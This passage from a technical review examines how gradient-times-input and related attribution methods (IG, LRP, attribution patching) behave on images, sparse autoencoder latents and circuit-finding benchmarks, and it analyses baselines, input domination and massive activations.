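Shah and colleagues blame what they call feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the informative features appear in other images. To test this, they put the digit on top in every image. The gradients of both networks then highlighted the digit and suppressed the decoy. The other methods did the same, except that LRP still marked the decoy on the ResNet-18. Leakage also largely disappeared in networks they had trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the image.

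Shah and colleagues did not test gradient-times-input, but we can work out what it would do. On BlockMNIST, it would mark the decoy's lines wherever the gradient does, because those lines are not zero. It would do better than the gradient on a simpler dataset from the same paper. Each input in that dataset has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1 and determines the label, and the rest are zero. In the experiments, ordinary networks had equally large gradients for all five positions, and Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for infinitely wide networks. Multiplying by the input removes the four empty positions and leaves the one that determined the label, but this works only because the uninformative positions are the ones that are zero.

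The right answer in BlockMNIST is also somewhat uncertain. The decoy carries no information about the label, and removing it rarely changes the predicted class, but removing it may still change the logit, which most of these methods explain. The results for IG and LRP are example maps, without scores.

Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on photographs. They kept either the pixels with the largest gradients or those with the smallest, and retrained networks on the masked images. When they kept fewer than about 40 per cent of the pixels, ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet were more accurate with the smallest-gradient pixels than with the largest-gradient ones. Dropping the input factor therefore does not guarantee a better map.

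### Competing with an edge filter

Adebayo and colleagues had compared saliency maps with edge detectors by how similar they looked. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, instead asked which of them finds the informative pixels. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on images of 64 by 64 pixels, with one of three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph from ImageNet. There were four tasks:

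- In the linear task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape scales the background instead of being added to it.
- In the rigid task, a T or an L appears in a random position and orientation.
- In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

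Clark and colleagues used 40,000 images per dataset, trained linear, fully connected and convolutional networks, and kept settings with an average accuracy of at least 80 per cent. They tested sixteen methods, including LRP and zero-baseline versions of IG and DeepLIFT, but not gradient-times-input. Their measures include the share of the total absolute score that falls on the informative pixels, and how far the scores would have to move across the image to match those pixels.

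They applied the same measures to four maps that ignore the network: the Sobel and Laplace edge filters, random noise, and the image itself with negative values set to zero. These four tended to score alike, and in some tasks they equalled or beat various attribution methods. The Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods in the rigid and XOR tasks when the background was smoothed noise.

This is a poor result for the attribution methods, but it does not show that their maps were copies of the edges, because a noisy map can also score below an edge filter. The rigid task suited the filters especially well, because the networks reached the required accuracy only when the shapes stood out strongly from the background, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tested a newer method, PatternLocal, on the same benchmark.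 On the rigid task with smoothed noise, PatternLocal did substantially better than the other attribution methods but no better than the edge filters, which the paper attributes to the shapes' sharp outlines.

A deeper problem is that the benchmark counts a pixel as informative if it is statistically related to the label or belongs to a shape, whether or not the network uses it. Suppose one pixel contains a signal s plus noise n, and a second contains only the noise n. The best linear model, S = x₁ − x₂, removes the noise and leaves the signal. With s = 1 and n = 3, the input is (4, 3) and gradient-times-input gives (4, −3). Those are the true contributions to the output, but the second pixel on its own is statistically unrelated to the label, so the benchmark counts its score as an error. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

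PatternAttribution would give (1, 0) here, because the second pixel does not covary with the output. On the benchmark, it did well in the linear task and less well in most of the others. Smoothed backgrounds, which contain many suppressors because neighbouring pixels share their noise, lowered the scores of most methods. XAI-TRIS therefore measures whether a map highlights the informative parts of the data, which a map that is faithful to the network may not do.

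Zero inputs also matter in the linear and multiplicative tasks. A missing T is as informative there as an L that is present, so the correct answer includes the place where the T would have been. A method with a zero baseline can credit that place only through the background noise.

### What another baseline moves

The natural remedy is to choose a baseline other than zero. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), also by Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, calls attribution without a baseline an ill-defined task, even for very simple models. Higgs and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network estimated the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a baseline of 0 °C everywhere, IG and Deep SHAP attributed the difference between the estimate of 15.4 °C and 0 °C mostly to the tropics and subtropics. With the average of 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, they attributed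 the difference between 2022 and the pre-industrial period, and the land and the mid-latitude oceans stood out. Both maps are defensible, but a reader who mistook the first for the second would wrongly conclude that the warming was mostly in the tropics and subtropics.

Even with a new baseline, IG gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline, whatever the model computes, because it multiplies by the difference between the two. With a white baseline, a black ball can receive credit but a white one scores zero. A grey baseline lets empty areas receive credit, as the blank inside of a handwritten 0 did in an example from Ancona and colleagues, but anything grey then scores zero. Higgs and colleagues used the average state as the IG baseline for the Lorenz-63 system, and all three variables still scored low around the centre of the attractor.

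We could place the baseline outside the range of the data so that no feature equals it. If the pixels run from 0 to 1 and the baseline is −9, the input factor only varies between 9 and 10. In a linear model, the map is then almost proportional to the gradient, which nearly eliminates input domination. But the scores are then relative to an impossible image, and in a deep network IG would average gradients over inputs unlike anything in the training data. Higgs and colleagues note that even an average of realistic inputs can be unrealistic. Points on the line between two realistic inputs can be unrealistic too.

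Averaging the scores over many baselines, such as a sample of training images, avoids relying on a single one. In a linear model, this is the same as using the mean baseline. The average score is (xᵢ − mean of x′ᵢ) · wᵢ, so a feature at its mean value still scores 0. In a nonlinear model, averaging can help. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 0, but baselines of −1 and 1 each give −1, and so does their average.

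For text, an all-zero embedding is a common baseline, but a language model normally doesn't receive one in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model trained to restore tokens that were randomly replaced with a special mask token. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all, so training includes fully masked text. The model therefore learns a representation of "no information at this position", which Madsen and colleagues use as the baseline when they attribute an output to the input tokens.

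Using the mask token as the baseline solves the problem of unfamiliar baselines better than a vector of zeros does, although a familiar baseline does not by itself make the scores faithful. Masking a word leaves an unknown token in its position, whereas deleting the word shortens the text. Scores relative to the mask therefore measure the effect of which word is there, and leave out any effect of there being a word at all.

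## The same product on activations inside language and vision models

Researchers who study a model's internals ask how much each neuron, attention head or layer contributed to an output. Like users of attribution maps, they need a reference to represent the component's absence. In activation patching, the reference comes from a second prompt. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then repeats the first run with one activation replaced by its value from the second, and records how much the output changes. This measures the effect directly, but it requires a separate run for every component.

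### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It gives a component with activation h on the first prompt and h′ on the second the score

(h − h′) · ∂S/∂h

with the gradient taken on the first prompt. If h is 3, h′ is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, replacing the activation should lower the output by about 1. Two forward passes and one backward pass produce the scores of every component. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, credit the method to a 2023 article by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda.

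If h′ is zero, the score becomes h · ∂S/∂h, or 1.5 in the example. This is gradient-times-input with the activations as the input and the later layers as the network. It estimates the effect of zero ablation, which means setting the activation to zero.

Unlike pixel values, activations are computed by the model's earlier layers. A ranking that merely follows the activations therefore still shows what the model has detected, though not how the later layers use it. Input domination here means that the ranking would stay much the same if we computed it for another output.

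### Latents that are mostly zero

Researchers often apply the product to sparse autoencoders, because single neurons can be hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector of activations x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b

Each vⱼ is a learned direction, ideally with one recognisable meaning, and b is a constant. The weights aⱼ are called latents. The common TopK form keeps only the k largest latents and sets the others to zero.

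These inputs are far sparser than an image of a handwritten digit. One autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 9B has 131,000 latents, of which about 103 are active at a time. By the earlier formula for sparse inputs, two maps of absolute values with unrelated gradients would have a Spearman correlation above 0.999999. Only the order of the active latents is therefore useful for comparing the maps.

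Zeros are less of a problem here than in images, because setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing, so zero is the correct estimate of its ablation effect. A large score may also be right for a large activation, since removing it changes the vector more. But if the activations vary much more than the gradients, the product will rank the active latents almost entirely by activation, and the gradient will add little. A fair test would compare how well the product and activation size each predict the effects of real ablations.

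### Tests against activation size

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, made this comparison on language models. Their method, GradSAE, multiplies each latent's activation by the gradient of the answer's logit and averages the products over the prompt's tokens. The alternative ranking averages only the activations. For each model, they kept only the questions about short passages that it had answered correctly. They then zeroed the highest-ranked latents at every token and counted how many answers were still exactly right.

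| Model and layer | Latents zeroed | Still correct, ranked by activation | Still correct, ranked by the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | about 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | half the usual active number | 69.5% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 25 | 10 | 80.0% | 58.1% |

The product found more damaging latents in every comparison. The gap was widest in the later layers of Gemma, where strongly active latents had less influence on the answer.

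Changing the question also altered the product ranking more than the activation ranking. For two questions about the same passage, the top halves of the activation rankings overlapped by 90 per cent, because most of the text was the same, while those of the product rankings overlapped by only 50 per cent. If activation size had determined the product ranking, that ranking would have changed as little as the activation ranking did.

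Part of the product's advantage may come from its sign. GradSAE keeps only latents with a positive score, which support the answer. The activation ranking can also include latents that work against the answer, and zeroing those would not weaken it. Ranking latents with positive gradients by activation would show how much of the advantage comes from the sign, but Shu and colleagues did not test this. When they zeroed more than one latent, their results also depended on how those latents interact.

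Dreyer and colleagues made a similar comparison on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. CLIP turns the image and the text into vectors and computes their cosine similarity y. For an autoencoder on the last layer, Dreyer and colleagues worked out what the product measures. If a small bias in the final normalisation is ignored, latent j gets the score

aⱼ · cⱼ · (tⱼ − y · sⱼ)

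where tⱼ is the cosine similarity between the latent's direction and the text, sⱼ is its similarity to the whole image vector, and cⱼ is a positive scaling factor.

The term in brackets can rank latents in the opposite order from their activations. Suppose y is 0.25 and all the scaling factors are 1. A latent with activation 8, text similarity 0.05 and image similarity 0.4 scores 8 · (0.05 − 0.1) = −0.4. Another with activation 2, text similarity 0.3 and image similarity 0.2 scores 2 · (0.3 − 0.05) = 0.5. The first latent is four times as active, but its score is negative, so removing it should make the image match the text better.

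Dreyer and colleagues tested the rankings on 50 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes. In the first test, they zeroed the ten highest-ranked latents one after another. In the second, they started with every latent at zero and restored them in rank order. Ranking by the product worked better than ranking by activation size in both tests. In two of the larger CLIP models, the most active latent sometimes contributed nothing to the match or counteracted it, as in the example.

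Their results also support keeping the activation in the score. The text similarity tⱼ alone (the Logit Lens score) predicted the effect of deleting latents less well than tⱼ times the activation. This product did about as well as gradient times activation when latents were deleted, but often worse when they were restored. IG with ten steps was generally better once many latents had been removed, but it took about ten times as much computation.

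However, the product did badly when Dreyer and colleagues averaged it over 500 random images and used the averages to choose latents for a particular class. The Logit Lens score, which doesn't depend on the image, did best in this test. A likely reason is that an average over unrelated images favours latents that are often active, whether or not they matter for the class.

They also used the product to find a fault in a classifier that separated melanomas from other skin lesions. Two of its most influential latents represented red or pink backgrounds. Adding red to the images lowered the classifier's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent and raised it on other lesions from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent, which confirmed that the classifier was using the colour.

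### A large activation with a small gradient

An individual latent can rank highly mainly because of its activation, even if the product predicts ablations better than activation size does. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) publish both factors for DINOv3, a vision transformer, applied to photographs of birds. They trained one autoencoder on the vectors for small patches of the image and another on the class token, a vector that summarises the whole image. To find which patch latents support a given class-token latent, they scored each patch latent by summing the absolute value of activation times gradient over the relevant patches. The table shows the four highest-ranked patch latents for one class-token latent.

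| Rank by product | Product score | Average activation | Average absolute gradient | Rank by gradient alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.14 | 339.67 | 0.016 | 3 |
| 2 | 24.86 | 238.85 | 0.004 | 146 |
| 3 | 18.21 | 59.24 | 0.008 | 20 |
| 4 | 16.43 | 33.04 | 0.006 | 51 |

The second latent has half the gradient of the third but four times its activation. Among the eight highest-ranked latents, the activations vary by a factor of 30 and the gradients by a factor of about 5, so the activations have more influence on the order.

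The rank of 146 makes the second latent look less relevant than it is, because the ranking by gradient includes latents that are inactive in the image. When Gu and colleagues selected 128 latents by gradient alone, 96 per cent of them were inactive in all the relevant patches. If the share was similar here, only about six of the 145 latents with larger gradients were active. The other 139 or so would be irrelevant to what the model used in this photograph.

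Gu and colleagues also checked the ranking by changing the patch latents and measuring the target's response. Changing the top-ranked latents shifted the target by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen active latents. The top-ranked latents had larger activations, so the changes to the patches were about four times as large. But the response per unit of change was also about ten times as large, so the gradient had contributed to the ranking. They did not test the most active latents for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much the gradient contributed.

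The activation factor also helped in choosing latents to steer the target, though the gradient alone worked slightly better when only a few latents were used. With more latents, steering with those chosen by the product affected the target more specifically and stayed stable under stronger changes.

The same latent ranked first for all three targets whose rankings Gu and colleagues illustrate, and changing it altered almost the entire image. They interpret it as a signal that an object is present elsewhere in the image. That signal may well matter for all three targets, but because it ranks first for each, it cannot explain what distinguishes one target from another.

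### When zeroing a latent is too large a step

The product assumes that the output responds to the removal of a latent roughly as it responds to a small change. This often fails when researchers trace effects from one TopK autoencoder to another in the next layer. Suppose the second autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring latents, and three latents score 5, 3 and 2.9. If removing a latent in the first autoencoder lowers the second score by 0.2, the third latent replaces the second. The second then drops from 3 to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 2.9, but a gradient-based estimate predicts that the second falls by 0.2 and the third doesn't change.

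*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that such exchanges are common. On five public pairs of autoencoders for small language models, zeroing one latent changed the next layer's selection in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left accounted for most of the total change. Reducing a latent by only 10 per cent changed the selection in 19 to 25 per cent of cases.

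On one of these pairs, the usual estimate had a median relative error of 0.739, where predicting no change would give 1. Li reduced this to 0.121 by applying the predicted changes to all the candidates' scores and then selecting the largest score again. Selecting the largest score again also improved estimates from IG.

But Li found that the corrected latents were worse than the uncorrected ones at predicting changes in the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. So the exchanges matter mainly for tracing which latents affect which others. They do not arise in the tests by Shu and Dreyer and their colleagues, where the gradient runs from a single autoencoder to the model's output.

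### Massive activations

Transformers also produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions, often at particular tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these can distort rankings of latents, even when the ranking uses measured ablation effects. In the middle layers of ten language models, one direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of activation variance.

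A TopK autoencoder can represent this direction in many ways, including with latents that point mostly elsewhere and cancel each other. Suppose the activation is 100 units long in the dominant direction. Two latents, each 500 units long, can reproduce it if each contributes 50 units in that direction and about 497 units sideways, in opposite directions. Zeroing one removes 50 units from the dominant direction and leaves about 497 sideways units uncancelled, so its ablation effect is very large even though the original activation had no sideways part.

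Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same data with different random seeds. They counted a latent as recurring if another run had learned nearly the same direction. In GPT-2, 47 per cent of latents recurred, but only 5.5 per cent of the 50 with the largest ablation effects did. In a separate test, removing only the part of each of these 50 latents that lay outside the dominant direction reproduced 97.5 per cent of the damage. This supports the explanation that the latents had been cancelling each other.

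Their main results concern ablation effects, but they also ranked the latents by gradient times activation and by IG. The table shows the share of the top 50 latents that recurred, first for ordinary autoencoders and then for ones trained with the dominant direction removed.

| Model | Ordinary: measured ablation | Ordinary: gradient times activation | Ordinary: IG | Direction removed: measured ablation | Direction removed: gradient times activation | Direction removed: IG |
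|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 12.5% | 7.0% | 73.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 17.0% | 11.0% | 94.5% | 93.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 45.5% | 34.0% | 93.5% | 63.0% | 86.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 16.0% | 31.0% | 94.5% | 46.5% | 88.0% |

The recurrence figures for Gemma-2-9B show that the product and the ablations chose very different latents, though recurrence does not measure accuracy. Of the top 50 latents by ablation, 46 recurred, compared with 8 of the top 50 by the product. Whether a latent recurs doesn't depend on how it was ranked, so the two lists can share at most 8 recurring latents and 4 non-recurring ones, or 12 in total. For Gemma-2-2B, the same calculation gives at most 29.

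The individual estimates could still be right despite this disagreement, because Delisle and Tan summed the absolute values of the product over all tokens, whereas the ablation measured the net change in the model's loss. A latent that helps with half the tokens and hurts equally with the other half gets a high product score but has little net effect. Using absolute values probably explains only part of the difference, though, because IG used them too, and once the dominant direction was gone, 88 per cent of its top latents in Gemma-2-9B recurred, compared with 46.5 per cent for the product.

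Using zero as the reference also matters here. Delisle and Tan repeated the ablations in GPT-2 but replaced each active latent's value with another nonzero value it had taken elsewhere. The share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 5.5 to 83 per cent. In Pythia-1.4B it rose only from 6 to 27.5 per cent, so the reference is not always the main problem.

Researchers who already have an autoencoder can leave out latents that are noticeably aligned with the dominant direction. This excluded at most 4 per cent of the latents in use and raised the share of selected latents that also ranked in the top 50 by ablation to between 77.5 and 96 per cent. In Pythia-1.4B, changing five of the selected latents then switched the model between "is" and "are" in 31.9 per cent of cases, compared with none before.

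### Finding circuits

In attribution patching between two prompts, an activation with the same value on both gets zero attribution because the method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two values. Massive activations often depend little on the text, so using a second prompt should remove much of their influence. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *Matryoshka attribution* uses, works with such pairs to find circuits, which are small sets of components that together carry out a task.

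The benchmark covers four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It keeps the highest-ranked components as a circuit, replaces the other components' activations with those from the second prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. The main score averages this over circuits of different sizes. A random ranking gets about 0.25, since even a random circuit works once it includes nearly all the components. The score can exceed 1 because a circuit can favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

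The trained method from *Matryoshka attribution* averaged 5.6 on the official test, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead over gradient-times-input and IG was statistically significant for whole components and for the connections between them. A second measure, compactness, gives more weight to small circuits that still produce the right answer. On this measure, IG did slightly better than the trained method for some kinds of component, which suggests that averaging the gradient between the two prompts helps find small circuits.

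The trained method is closely related to both. Its first training step adjusts the scores by the product of gradient and activation difference, minus a weighted average over all the components. Averaged over many possible circuit sizes, this step amounts to a form of IG. Later steps recompute the product while other components are partly replaced, so the scores can reflect how components work together, unlike scores from a single gradient of the unchanged model.

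The weaker gradient-based methods agreed with the trained method about attention heads but not about MLP layers. AttnLRP, which changes the backward pass in a similar way to RelP, agreed much more closely with the trained method. This fits the earlier test of RelP on GPT-2 Large, where changing only the backward pass made the estimates for MLP layers far more accurate.
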